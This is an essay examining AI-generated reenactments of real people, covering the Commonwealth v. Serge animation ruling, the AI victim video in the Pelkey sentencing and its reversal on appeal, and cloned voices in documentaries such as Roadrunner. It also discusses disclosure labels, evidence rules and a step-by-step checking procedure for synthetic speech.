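The best-known ruling on what to leave out of a reenactment concerns a cartoon-like animation with no voices. Michael Serge shot and killed his wife in Pennsylvania in 2001 and said that she had attacked him with a knife. At his trial, the prosecution played a computer animation of its theory that he shot her in the back and then through the heart as she knelt on the living-room floor.

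In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the conviction and approved the use of the animation. It treated the animation as an illustration of the experts' testimony. Such an illustration had to represent the evidence fairly and accurately, it had to be relevant, and its value had to outweigh the danger of unfair prejudice. On the last point the court relied heavily on what the animators had left out:

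| Left out of the animation | What it could have added |
|---|---|
| Sounds | Affect, such as a scream, or a claim if the figures spoke |
| Facial expressions | Affect, such as his rage or her fear |
| Lifelike or evocative movement | Affect, and claims about small actions no expert had described |
| Transitions between scenes | An inference about how one moment led to the next |
| Blood and wounds | Horror in the jurors, which could turn into a harsher view of him |

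The blood belongs with the effects on an audience. It doesn't fit neatly into the earlier categories, since it would show nothing about what either person said or felt.

Stripping the animation this way removed emphasis and feeling but left the prosecution's claims in place, including the damaging claim that Mrs Serge was kneeling. The defence could challenge that claim by cross-examining the expert who had testified to it. The trial judge also ruled on the animation before the jury saw it, and told jurors not to confuse art with reality.

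The remedy is hard to apply to speech because a voice clone must have some pitch and timing, whereas animators can leave a figure's face blank. A lawyer who applied the *Serge* list strictly to the brakes testimony would have to present it as text on a screen.

### The Pelkey video

The first prominent American case involving an AI-generated person speaking in court was a sentencing, where the rules are looser than at trial. In November 2021, Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck at a stoplight in Chandler, Arizona, and walked towards the car of Gabriel Horcasitas, who shot him. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a first jury's guilty verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025.

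*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) gives the fullest account of the hearing on 1 May 2025. Nearly 50 people sent the judge written statements, and ten spoke. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, went last. She described how often she had wondered what her brother might say at the hearing, then played a video of nearly four minutes. She had written the script. Her husband and his business partner edited and animated a photograph of Pelkey and gave it a cloned voice. The two men had made similar videos of dead company founders for corporate clients.

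The avatar first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The video also contained real footage of him. Later the avatar addressed "Gabriel Horcasitas, the man who shot me".

Wales tried to keep to what she knew. She told Martinson that she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, but that the choice was his to make, so she had the avatar say only that he believed in forgiveness. She also left out any request for a particular sentence, because she didn't know how many years he would have wanted. That is more care than many scriptwriters take, though the script still went well beyond anything her brother was known to have said:

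| What the avatar said | What could support it |
|---|---|
| "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives" | His sister's knowledge of his beliefs |
| "I always have, and I still do" | Nothing for the second half, which is about his beliefs after the shooting |
| "In another life, we probably could have been friends" | Nothing beyond her guess |
| That the video truly represented who he was | The opinion of the people who made it |

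Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, discussed the second line with Martinson. She said that a violent crime can change a person's lifelong beliefs, and that a court had no way to find out whether this one had.

Wales told USA Today that the aim of the video was to humanize her brother and "to make a judge feel" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), she says that she meant to sway him, and asks whether anyone comes out of a film complaining that it was too powerful. Her question is fair for victim impact statements in general, which exist partly to show a judge what a family has lost. A sister who weeps while describing her brother is also trying to move the judge, but the judge then knows that the feelings on display are hers.

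Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He said he felt it was genuine, and that "his obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas reflects the character I heard about today". So the judge heard the one statement that Wales had deliberately kept out of the script, that her brother forgave Horcasitas. The family's own lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, also told NPR that it was "a message of forgiveness", according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. A general belief in forgiveness apparently became forgiveness of the killer when it was addressed to him in the victim's face and voice. A checker who compared each line with what Wales knew about her brother would have passed "I believe in forgiveness" and missed that implication.

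Lang also remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Wales had left the subject out because she didn't know what sentence her brother would have wanted, but Lang treated the omission as a reflection of Pelkey's view. Checking the script for unsupported claims wouldn't have caught this, because the script made no claim about the sentence. Wales could have prevented the misunderstanding by saying that she didn't know.

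Lang then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter. That was Arizona's presumptive term, the normal starting point, and the longest available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. According to the appeal court's opinion, the state had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Several early reports got this wrong, including LegalMatch's, which gave the state's request as nine and a half.

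### The arguments on appeal

Horcasitas's lawyer at sentencing, Jason Lamm, was taken aback by the video but did not object. He told Martinson he saw no basis for an objection because victims have so much freedom in what they present. Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours.

Another lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued the appeal. According to an Associated Press report in the Akron Legal News, she said that the video did not disclose who had written the avatar's words, that nobody had offered evidence that they reflected Pelkey's views, and that Horcasitas had no real chance to rebut them. She also said the recreation carried an "undue emotional weight" and gave the words an air of authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud.

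The state answered that the video was reliable. According to Bot Mutiny, it argued that the script reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, that the two had been close, and that the script was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read out at the hearing. Prosecutors also argued that Lang hadn't considered the video when he chose the sentence.

The family had its own lawyer in the appeal and filed a brief separate from the state's, according to the docket for the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). Gattuso had earlier told Martinson that Arizona lets victims present their statements in any form, that the video wasn't much different from a slideshow, and that a defendant can answer with statements of his own. Six people had sent letters for Horcasitas and three had spoken for him. Mealey's reported that the state and the family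 both argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

The two sides disagreed about whether the video named its author, probably because they were describing different things. Wales introduced the video in person, so everybody in the room could gather that it was her work. The avatar's opening lines disclose that software made the picture and the voice, but not that Wales wrote the words. An avatar made the same way could have read a letter that Pelkey wrote.

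The reliability argument has a deeper weakness. Closeness to Pelkey is a good reason to trust a relative's description of his character, but a much poorer reason to trust a new sentence in his name describing how he felt about his killer, a subject the two can't have discussed. Consistency with what Pelkey had written doesn't help much either, because countless sentences are consistent with any letter, and the writer never thought of most of them. Nearly all of them fail the test set out earlier, that someone who accepts the record must also accept that the person said it.

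### What the court decided

In *State v. Horcasitas*, No. 1 CA-CR 25-0191 (30 September 2026), a three-judge panel of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. The panel noted that no Arizona court had previously ruled on an AI-generated depiction of a victim offered as a victim impact statement.

Because Lamm hadn't objected, the panel reviewed the sentence only for fundamental error, a standard that is deliberately hard for a defendant to meet. It then compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, an earlier case in which a man received a death sentence for killing a police officer. The photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the Arizona Supreme Court had thought that they came close to the line. (Gault calls *Rose* a 2007 murder case, which is the year of the killing. The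 ruling came in 2013.)

The panel held that "the AI video crossed that line". Unlike the graveside photographs, which recorded something that had happened, the video did not "reflect actual events", and it presented thoughts that came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

The panel's most useful point for reenactments generally was that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice and opinions. When Wales says "I think Chris would have forgiven him", a judge hears a sister's opinion and can allow for her love and grief, but the judge can't make that allowance when the avatar speaks. Wales herself told reporters after the hearing, "This is an opinion", according to KVIA, but the video put that opinion in the first person and attributed it to her brother.

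The state could point to the avatar's opening explanation that it was made with AI. The panel answered that the avatar then called the video a true representation of Pelkey, and concluded, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Lang's remarks support this conclusion, because he acknowledged that he was watching AI and immediately called it genuine.

Still, this comes from one judge on one afternoon, and the sentence can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a notice that software made the voice can't cure a false impression about who thought of the words. That must be right, because such a notice doesn't address who wrote them. On the broad reading, even a notice saying "Stacey wrote every word of this, and Chris never said any of it" would have failed. That may be true, but the case doesn't test it, since the video contained no such notice.

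The panel conceded that the record did not show precisely how the video had affected the sentence, but found "no question it played a role", and held that relying on it had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair". It did not object to the real footage embedded in the video.

According to Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the court held that the synthetic part was unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Gault writes that the court ruled the video carried "undue emotional weight", but those were the defence's words. On Brown's account, an avatar showing no emotion would also fail if it spoke the same script, whereas a calmer avatar might have passed if the fault had been too much emotion.

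### A message of forgiveness and the longest sentence

Horcasitas's complaint about this video is odd, because the avatar was gentle with him and asked for no particular punishment, whereas the family had asked for the maximum, according to CBS News. Yet he got the longest term available, a year and a half more than the prosecution wanted.

Lamm's explanation is that the video weighed against the mitigating factors. He told Martinson that the judge found three of these, that Horcasitas had remorse and a clean record in his favor, and that the judge could not lawfully find any aggravating factor. By imposing the presumptive term anyway, Lamm argued, Lang had in effect used the victim statement as an aggravating factor. This fits Lang's comment about Pelkey's character, because the loss seems greater, and the crime may look worse, when the victim seems forgiving.

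That explanation is plausible, but there are other possible reasons for the prison sentence. Ten and a half years was the default, and the judge may have thought the mitigating factors too weak to justify less. He had also heard ten speakers and received nearly 50 letters, any of which could have influenced him. Wales told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the opinion refers to it several times.

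The comparison with the state's request is also less stark than it looks. Horcasitas had pleaded guilty to endangerment, for a shot that hit another vehicle, and received more than two years for it. Prosecutors wanted the two terms served one after the other, for a total of more than eleven years. Lang let them run at the same time, so the total was ten and a half. By Lamm's own account, his client will serve less time than the state requested.

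So nobody can say whether the video lengthened the sentence, shortened it or had some effect in both directions. The panel didn't need to know, because the judge had relied on something unreliable either way. Makers can't infer a reenactment's effect on an audience from the tone of its script. A kind message may harm the person it is kind to, and the only way to find out is to compare people who watch the video with people who get the same words from the sister.

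The resentencing will be a little like such a comparison. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the avatar's script herself, to the same judge, and said, "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." We could learn almost nothing from this as an experiment, because Lang has already seen the video and an appeal court has since corrected him. As of early October, the court had not set a date.

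### What the ruling leaves open

The largest open question is how courts would treat a reenactment that uses the victim's own words. Sellitti, who criticized the Pelkey video, told Martinson that Wales could have had the avatar read something her brother had written about forgiveness. Such material existed in at least some form, since Pelkey's brother read Pelkey's own writing to the court and the state relied on it.

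Much of the panel's reasoning would not apply to such a video, because the words would not come from the sister's imagination and the court could check them against the page. But the panel's concern about the victim's "own voice" might still apply, since a letter doesn't record how he would have sounded. Melanie Foote of Kentucky's public defender agency warned Martinson that generative AI may attach "inflection or tone or facial expressions" that don't belong to the person. Real words could also take on a new meaning in the courtroom. If Pelkey had once written to a friend that he believed in forgiveness, and an avatar spoke that sentence while looking at Horcasitas, the judge would probably hear him forgiving his killer, as Lang did.

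Under the court's reasoning, the brother's reading is the better model. He read Pelkey's words in a voice that obviously wasn't Pelkey's, as a lawyer's colleague does when reading a deposition aloud. A letter read in a cloned voice would have a stronger claim to be allowed than the Wales script, but the clone would add little that a judge legitimately needs and much that could mislead. A court that allowed such a reading should at least require the whole letter, its date and its recipient's name.

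Advance notice is another issue for later cases. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Martinson that he would want to see an AI statement before the hearing, so that the other side could object and the judge could rule. The animation in *Serge* went through roughly that process. Arizona doesn't require victims to disclose their statements beforehand. Gattuso saw the video the day before the hearing, and the prosecutors later said they hadn't known what the family planned. Lamm first saw it when it played at the hearing.

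The decision also binds trial courts only in Arizona, and it concerns a judge at sentencing. The same worry would be greater with a jury deciding guilt, or with an avatar whose answers came from a language model trained on the victim's texts and emails. Foote worries that judges might allow AI-written statements without understanding how they differ from the Pelkey video. There would be even less reason to trust an AI-written script than one written by Pelkey's sister, who knew him.

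### The federal rules of evidence

Since December 2024, Rule 107 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has governed illustrative aids in US federal courts. These aids help jurors understand the evidence but aren't evidence themselves. They include diagrams and, in most cases, animations like the one in *Serge*. A judge may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors normally can't take it into the jury room, and the parties must put it in the trial record where practicable.

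A cloned voice reading the brakes deposition would fit this rule badly, because jurors would hear the witness's testimony, which is evidence, and the voice, which is at most an aid, at the same time. A human reader conveys the words just as well, so the clone is of little use, and a little prejudice would outweigh that.

The only rule specific to machine-generated evidence is still a proposal. Draft Rule 707, which the judiciary opened to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert. It could not take effect before December 2027. The rule is aimed at software that draws conclusions, so it probably would not cover a clone that merely reads a transcript. But if a lawyer offered a generated face as evidence of how upset the witness was, the face would amount to an opinion on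 a disputed question. The lawyer would then have to show that the method was reliable, which would be impossible without a recording of the witness.

A federal judge in New York is leading work on a separate rule for deepfakes, according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*. Such a rule would address fakes that someone passes off as authentic, not openly labelled reenactments.

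None of these rules would apply at a federal sentencing hearing like the one in the Pelkey case, because the only rules of evidence that apply at sentencing are those on privilege. The defendant would have to rely on due process, as Horcasitas did.

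## Documentaries that voice the dead, and whether a label is enough

Documentary makers don't need a judge's permission to play a generated voice, and viewers can't cross-examine whoever chose the words or the tone. Viewers mostly know only what the filmmakers disclose. The best-known dispute over an AI voice in a documentary began because the filmmakers didn't disclose it in the film.

### The three lines in Roadrunner

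Morgan Neville assembled the narration of *Roadrunner* from clips of Anthony Bourdain speaking on television, radio, podcasts and audiobooks. Bourdain died by suicide in 2018. Neville couldn't find recordings of three quotations he wanted, so he commissioned a voice clone.

Helen Rosner's New Yorker article of July 2021, which Language Log's *Deep fake audio* quotes at length, includes the wording of one of the generated passages. The artist David Choe reads out an e-mail from Bourdain that begins "Dude, this is a crazy thing to ask, but I'm curious". Choe's voice then fades into a software-generated version of Bourdain's, which continues "and my life is sort of shit now", followed by "You are successful, and I am successful, and I'm wondering: Are you happy?"

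Neville told Rosner that viewers probably couldn't identify the other lines, "and you're not going to know". Pindrop, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic speech, took this as a challenge. According to its *Are Deepfakes the Rising Threat in Fraud?* (2021), its program scored every four-second stretch of speech in the film, and its staff reviewed the 30 highest-scoring stretches. They threw out false alarms, such as those where Bourdain's lips visibly moved, and were left with three clips totaling less than 50 seconds in a film of 118 minutes. Fifty seconds is only about 13 four-second stretches, so probably more than half of the 30 were real speech.

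In one of the clips Pindrop found, Bourdain talks about the "relentless instinct to fuck up a good thing" that he saw in people who cook or write for a living. Pindrop's account doesn't quote the third clip. By February 2026, Neville had still identified only the Choe e-mail, according to The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*.

Pindrop found the line about chefs and writers in an interview that Bourdain gave for his 60th birthday in 2016. But Neville had told Variety that the generated lines were sentences "that Tony wrote that he never spoke aloud". Neville's description is accurate if Bourdain answered the interviewer by e-mail. If they talked, Bourdain did speak the sentences aloud, and the interviewer may have tidied them for print. A checker would want to know whether the interview was written or spoken, but viewers of the film had no reason to ask.

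Neville also had to choose how Bourdain would sound. In remarks to GQ that Complex quotes, he said his team fed more than ten hours of audio into a model and had to decide between Bourdain's speaking voice and his "narrator" voice, which had changed a great deal over the years and at one stage became "very performative and sing-songy". Nothing in the despairing e-mail shows whether it should sound like a man talking to a friend or a man presenting a television programme, so the filmmakers made that choice themselves.

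### What people objected to

Some of the anger concerned permission. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and his literary executor, who felt that Bourdain "would have been cool with that", according to The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'*. Ottavia Bourdain, who had separated from him before his death, replied on Twitter that she "certainly was NOT the one" who said so. She said she had given an interview and supplied some footage but otherwise had little to do with the film, according to The A.V. Club's *Ottavia Bourdain denies giving permission to recreate Anthony Bourdain’s voice*. In a statement to Variety, Neville said he had the blessing of the estate and the literary agent.

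Permission matters for other reasons, but it can't show that the clone was faithful. An executor can license a voice without knowing how Bourdain would have read that e-mail. A living subject can at least object. Guzmán (2026), in *AI-generated Billy Joel documentary premieres at film festival*, describes *1971: Billy Joel's Lost Interview*, which uses a generated Joel to re-create an interview from that year. Joel's team has said he doesn't endorse the film, according to 98.3 TRY's *New Billy Joel Doc Uses AI To Recreate Singer From 1971 Interview* (2026).

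Other critics felt deceived. In The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, a critic writes that he had wondered whether the e-mail scene was a reconstruction and "was duped". The Nation's *Bourdain's Wake* argues that distrust of the voice leads to distrust of the film's other choices, such as leaving out Asia Argento, whom Bourdain had dated. Dominic Lees, an AI expert, told a 2025 conference on documentary ethics that he could no longer watch a Neville film without thinking "You deliberately deceived me."

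In 2026, Neville defended the lines by saying that Bourdain's friends and the producers all knew, and that the lines were "like an Easter egg". Makers hope people will find Easter eggs, which is hard to reconcile with his remark "you're not going to know". He also said he hadn't used the technique since and would hesitate to use it again.

### Do genuine words make the scene honest?

The argument for Neville is that Bourdain composed the words, the film quoted them accurately, and a director may present an accurate quotation in whatever way makes it vivid. "I wasn't putting words into his mouth," Neville said. Lydia Tenaglia, who produced Bourdain's television series and consulted on the film, made the same case to MovieMaker in 2022. "Those were his words," she said, adding that documentary makers already use re-creations, sound effects and suggestive editing.

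In Limbong's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?*, the critic Jason Sheehan found the AI recreation of Bourdain's voice creepy but not wrong. He said that making Lincoln praise a new Subaru would be a problem, but that this was a dead man's voice speaking words that already existed.

The reply is that the scene leads viewers to believe both that Bourdain wrote the words, which is true, and that he said them aloud, which he never did as far as anyone knows. Rosner's reaction is good evidence of this, because she asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own e-mail. She became suspicious because people rarely record themselves reading their e-mails. The other two lines gave viewers no such reason for suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain's voice are only a taste* (2021) observes that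 almost nobody noticed them.

A genuine recording would have shown that Bourdain was willing to say into a microphone that his life had gone wrong, and whether he sounded exhausted, embarrassed or half joking. His words "This is a crazy thing to ask" fit any of those moods. Audiences will listen closely for such evidence in a film that tries to understand a man who killed himself.

Tenaglia remembered the question in the scene as something like "Do you ever stop and wonder is it all worth it?", though she admitted she couldn't recall the exact line. The e-mail asked Choe whether he was happy. Her version is much darker and sounds closer to a comment on Bourdain's death. One person's hazy memory proves little, and knowing how Bourdain died could explain the change even if the voice had no effect. But a checker should look for this kind of drift.

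Viewers of *Roadrunner* had good reason to trust the narration in Bourdain's voice, because all of it is genuine except the AI-generated lines, which the film does not identify. The defense that nobody treats a film's narration as evidence might hold for a film with an ordinary narrator, but it does not hold for this one.

The claim that the clone was just another tool is also doubtful, because the voice itself added to the line's impact. Choe was already reading the e-mail and could have finished it with the same words, but Tenaglia thought that the line had "an incredible impact" in Bourdain's own voice. If that extra impact depended on viewers believing that they were hearing Bourdain, the film got it by misleading them. Otherwise, Neville could have added a notice and lost very little.

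### An actor reading the same letter

Sheehan asked whether the scene was so different from Ken Burns having the actor Sam Waterston read Lincoln's letters in *The Civil War*. The difference is that viewers can mistake the AI voice for a recording of Bourdain, whose recorded voice fills the rest of *Roadrunner*. Lincoln died before anybody could record and play back speech, so no viewer who knows roughly when he lived will take Waterston for a recording.

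An actor adds as much to a letter as a clone does. Waterston chose where to pause and which words to stress, and a bad reading could make Lincoln seem pompous or sentimental. But viewers can attribute the reading to the actor. This difference doesn't depend on AI. If Neville had hired a gifted impressionist to finish reading the e-mail and told nobody, the film would have misled people in the same way. A clone of a living narrator's voice would have been about as innocent as Waterston's reading.

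Josh Liljenquist, who makes short human-interest videos, distinguishes three ways to present a person's words in *Whose voice is a documentary asking us to hear?* (2026). A recording preserves a particular act of speaking, an actor gives a new performance of existing words, and a synthetic voice can make a new performance resemble the original speaker.

Some voice clones include an actor's performance. For *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022), a six-part Netflix series, the software company Resemble AI (2022) built a clone of Warhol's voice from 3 minutes and 12 seconds of recordings from the 1970s and 1980s. Producers blended it with readings by the actor Bill Irwin, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The director, Andrew Rossi, said they tried mixtures with roughly 75% to 80% of the AI voice and 15% to 20% of Irwin's performance, and varied the blend through the series. According to NAB Amplify,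 this human involvement let Rossi shift the emotion of a line. Viewers therefore heard Irwin's and Rossi's choices in a voice close to Warhol's.

### Two films that voiced diaries openly

Rossi's series was much more candid than *Roadrunner*. He had the Andy Warhol Foundation's permission, and Netflix Tudum's *‘The Andy Warhol Diaries’ Netflix Doc Trailer* told readers before the release that AI would voice Warhol's words. The diaries also suited voicing unusually well, because Warhol had spoken much of the material aloud when he dictated them over the telephone to his colleague Pat Hackett. But Hackett typed them up and edited them for publication, so even a perfect reading of the book would not reproduce the calls.

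The notice didn't cover what the voice's manner implied about Warhol. The critic Daniel D'Addario, whom Primetimer quotes, heard "a flat, almost robotic recapitulation" and thought the series portrayed a man alienated from his feelings. Rossi chose an AI voice partly because Warhol had said he wanted "to be a machine". Warhol did cultivate a blank manner in public, which gives the flatness some support, but that doesn't show that he was blank on the phone to a trusted colleague. A viewer who knows software made the voice may still think its coldness was Warhol's.

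*Endurance* (2024), directed by Elizabeth Chai Vasarhelyi, Jimmy Chin and Natalie Hewit, recreates the voices of Ernest Shackleton and members of his 1914 Antarctic expedition to read from their diaries. TechRadar reports that the makers chose this over casting voice actors. The Ukrainian company Respeecher worked partly from a wax cylinder. According to The Irish Times' *Ernest Shackleton’s adventure is told in his own voice* (2024), only three and a half minutes of Shackleton's speech were available, and the crew's voices came from interviews they gave after the voyage. (The Irish Times counts six crew members and Respeecher five.) The voices and the words they read therefore come from different periods of the men's lives.

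Respeecher used voice conversion, in which a person speaks the text and software changes the voice. A manager at the company told The Irish Times that AI can copy a voice, but "you still need a human voice for that". So somebody other than Shackleton performed his diary and decided how frightened or determined he should sound.

Nobody hid the use of AI, but Vasarhelyi told TechSpective (*‘Endurance’ Is A Journey Across Time And Technology*, 2024) that audiences were hearing "the actual voices of Shackleton and his men narrating their own diaries". The synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes' *Endurance* page also uses both phrases "unprecedented AI tools" and "the actual voices". A trusting reader could easily conclude that AI had cleaned up old recordings of the men reading their diaries. A reviewer for Critical Popcorn (2024) wrote that the technique works so well that "you don't even question it".

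### Moving photographs and invented settings

The disputes of autumn 2026 were about pictures. Ava DuVernay's *14th*, about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, animates black-and-white photographs of Black Americans from the period after slavery. Piwoński (2026) reports in *Kolejny głośny film z problemami po ujawnieniu użycia AI* that the people in them blink and smile. In The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026), DuVernay defended the film by saying it did not fabricate a person, make an avatar or "approximate someone's voice that said something they didn't say". She said that it animated public-domain photographs and that audiences felt closer to the period.

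That answers a charge of inventing words, and nobody speaks in these shots, so they aren't reenactments in the full sense. But a smile conveys emotion, and if a sitter looks solemn in the photograph and smiles in the film, viewers get an impression of that person's mood that no evidence supports. This could matter in a film about people who had recently been enslaved. Showing the untouched photograph for a few seconds first would let viewers see what had changed.

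Matthew Miele's *Vincent Price: What Keeps Us Alive* places archive material in AI-generated settings but doesn't recreate the actor himself. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026), critic Monica Castillo describes generated theaters, hometowns, beaches and backstage areas, with clips of Price's films playing in empty cinemas. She mainly complains that these settings are ugly and distracting, which a label can't fix. They could also mislead, since a film playing to empty seats may suggest that nobody came to see it.

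| Film | Source record | What the makers generated | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadrunner* | An e-mail, apparently a published interview, and a third text that Neville hasn't identified | Under 50 seconds of Bourdain's voice | Nothing in the film |
| *The Andy Warhol Diaries* | Dictated diaries and about three minutes of speech | Narration that blends a clone with an actor | That AI voiced his words, with permission |
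| *Endurance* | Expedition diaries and a few recordings | Shackleton's and his crew's voices reading the diaries | That the film used AI, but also that the voices were "actual" |
| *14th* | Still photographs | Blinks, smiles and an impression of depth | DuVernay explained the technique to the press |
| *Vincent Price* | Photographs and film clips | Settings around the archive material | Castillo mentions no notice |

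### What a label can say

The label "This film uses AI" tells viewers that something is synthetic. A better label also identifies which part is synthetic, and the best ones identify the record that part is based on. The publicity for *Endurance* mentioned AI and the diaries but misidentified the synthetic part. The notice for So Ordered specifies precisely which parts of the delivery the model produced.

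A vague label can mislead viewers about both the genuine and the generated parts of a film. If *Roadrunner* had opened with "This film contains AI-generated audio," viewers could not have known which lines were generated, since those lines take up only about 0.7% of the running time. Some would have doubted genuine recordings of Bourdain, and others might have decided that software had invented the e-mail. A full label for that scene could read: "Bourdain wrote this e-mail but never recorded it. Software made the voice, and the film-makers chose the tone." A fair objection is that this label, at 18 words, is almost as long as the 21 generated words it explains. The film would not have needed a label if it had let Choe keep reading the e-mail.

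The Archival Producers Alliance, an organization of documentary researchers and producers, has published a toolkit on transparency. According to Liljenquist's summary, it suggests labeling the synthetic material, giving it a distinct visual treatment, or having a narrator or someone in the film acknowledge it. The toolkit warns against relying only on notices at the beginning or end, because viewers miss them and other people cut films into excerpts. The e-mail scene could easily be watched on a phone as a clip, without the opening notice.

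A distinct visual treatment doesn't help much with a cloned voice, since viewers may be watching archive footage while it speaks. Liljenquist points out that a blind viewer could hear a convincing voice and miss the caption that explains it. He suggests an audible introduction or a line in the audio description, with captions for viewers who can't hear it. His model sentence, "Her letters are read by an actor," lets people understand that they are hearing a performance before they take it as testimony.

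### The European disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A clone of Bourdain's voice that viewers take for a recording fits the second half of this definition very well, but a lawyer might dispute whether a dead man is an "existing" person.

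For work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the Act requires the maker only to disclose that the generated content exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". Documentaries are creative, but their makers also expect audiences to believe them, so it isn't obvious how far this allowance should apply to them. Even on a generous reading, Neville's failure to disclose the generated content would not have met the requirement.

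The rule requires little more than disclosing that something is synthetic. The opening line imagined above, "This film contains AI-generated audio", might well be enough for a film that counts as creative work. But viewers would still not know which lines to doubt or whether Bourdain wrote them, so a producer who wants them to understand the scene will have to do more than the law requires.

### Do labels change what people believe or feel?

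Experiments suggest that a bare AI label makes people doubt true statements. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines false. It seems to have arisen because people assumed that AI had written the whole headline unsupervised, and a vague notice on Bourdain's e-mail would invite the same mistake.

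Labels may have much less effect on whether a message moves people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to the size of the shift. This is not very surprising for arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them, but a recording of a man's despair is persuasive only because the despair is his.

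Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) is closer to the present problem because it tested video. In three experiments with roughly 200 people each, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The Arizona appeal court reached a similar view of disclaimers, based on a single case.

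None of these studies used a dead person's genuine words in a cloned voice. A test for *Roadrunner* would have to ask separately about the recording and the feeling, because a label could correct one and leave the other alone. Suppose four groups of 40 people who don't know the film watch different versions of the e-mail scene, with results like these:

| Version | Think Bourdain recorded the e-mail | Average rating of his despair (1–7) |
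|---|---|---|
| Choe reads to the end | 1 of 40 | 4.2 |
| Clone, no notice | 30 of 40 | 5.5 |
| Clone, "contains AI-generated audio" at the start | 16 of 40 | 5.4 |
| Clone, full label just before the line | 3 of 40 | 5.3 |

With these invented numbers, the full label nearly removes the false belief about a recording, while the vague one only halves it. Neither label much reduces the despair people hear, which stays more than a point above what they hear when Choe reads the same words. A director who got this result could honestly say that the audience knew the voice was synthetic, but not that the voice had added nothing. The director could then either record a less mournful version and test it again, or let Choe finish the e-mail.

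## A checking procedure from script to audience

An audience test like the one imagined for the Bourdain e-mail measures what a finished scene leads people to believe, but not why they believe it. If viewers of the brakes film think the witness was careless, the cause could be a typing error in the transcript, an invented clause, a wrongly stressed word or a sigh. Recruiting hundreds of viewers also takes more time and money than reading a transcript, so the film-maker should run the quicker, cheaper checks first and test the audience last.

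Suppose the film uses both sentences of the brakes testimony, along with the lawyer's questions. A voice clone speaks the answers, a generated face moves in time with them, and a caption explains that software made the voice and the face.

### Six checks in order

| Step | Who or what judges | What counts as failure | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the record | A person, who listens to any recording | An unclear or disputed word that nobody has settled | That the transcriber heard the witness correctly |
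| 2. Compare words | Software, then a transcriber who hasn't seen the script | Any difference that the film doesn't disclose | Anything about delivery |
| 3. Compare claims | A language model flags claims and a person decides | Any claim that the record doesn't support | What people infer from supported claims |
| 4. Compare emphasis | Ten listeners who don't know the intended stresses | A stress that most of them hear and the record doesn't support | That the witness stressed the same words |
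| 5. Compare affect | Listeners, and people who read only the transcript | Clearly more or less feeling than readers find in the words | How the witness sounded or felt |
| 6. Test the audience | Hundreds of people in separate groups | Viewers may differ from readers by more than an agreed margin | Anything about conclusions the test didn't cover |

After a correction at one step, the later steps have to be repeated. If the word check turns up a mistake, the line has to be generated again with the voice clone, and the new take will differ in stress and mood. A film-maker who had already paid listeners to judge the old take would have to pay them again.

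Fixing the source record means choosing one text and keeping it unchanged. For this testimony, that text is the certified transcript, with the lawyer's questions and any corrections the witness submitted. If a word remains in doubt, the film-maker should drop the line or tell viewers about the doubt.

The word check covers the script and then the finished audio, and a single undisclosed difference in either fails the film.

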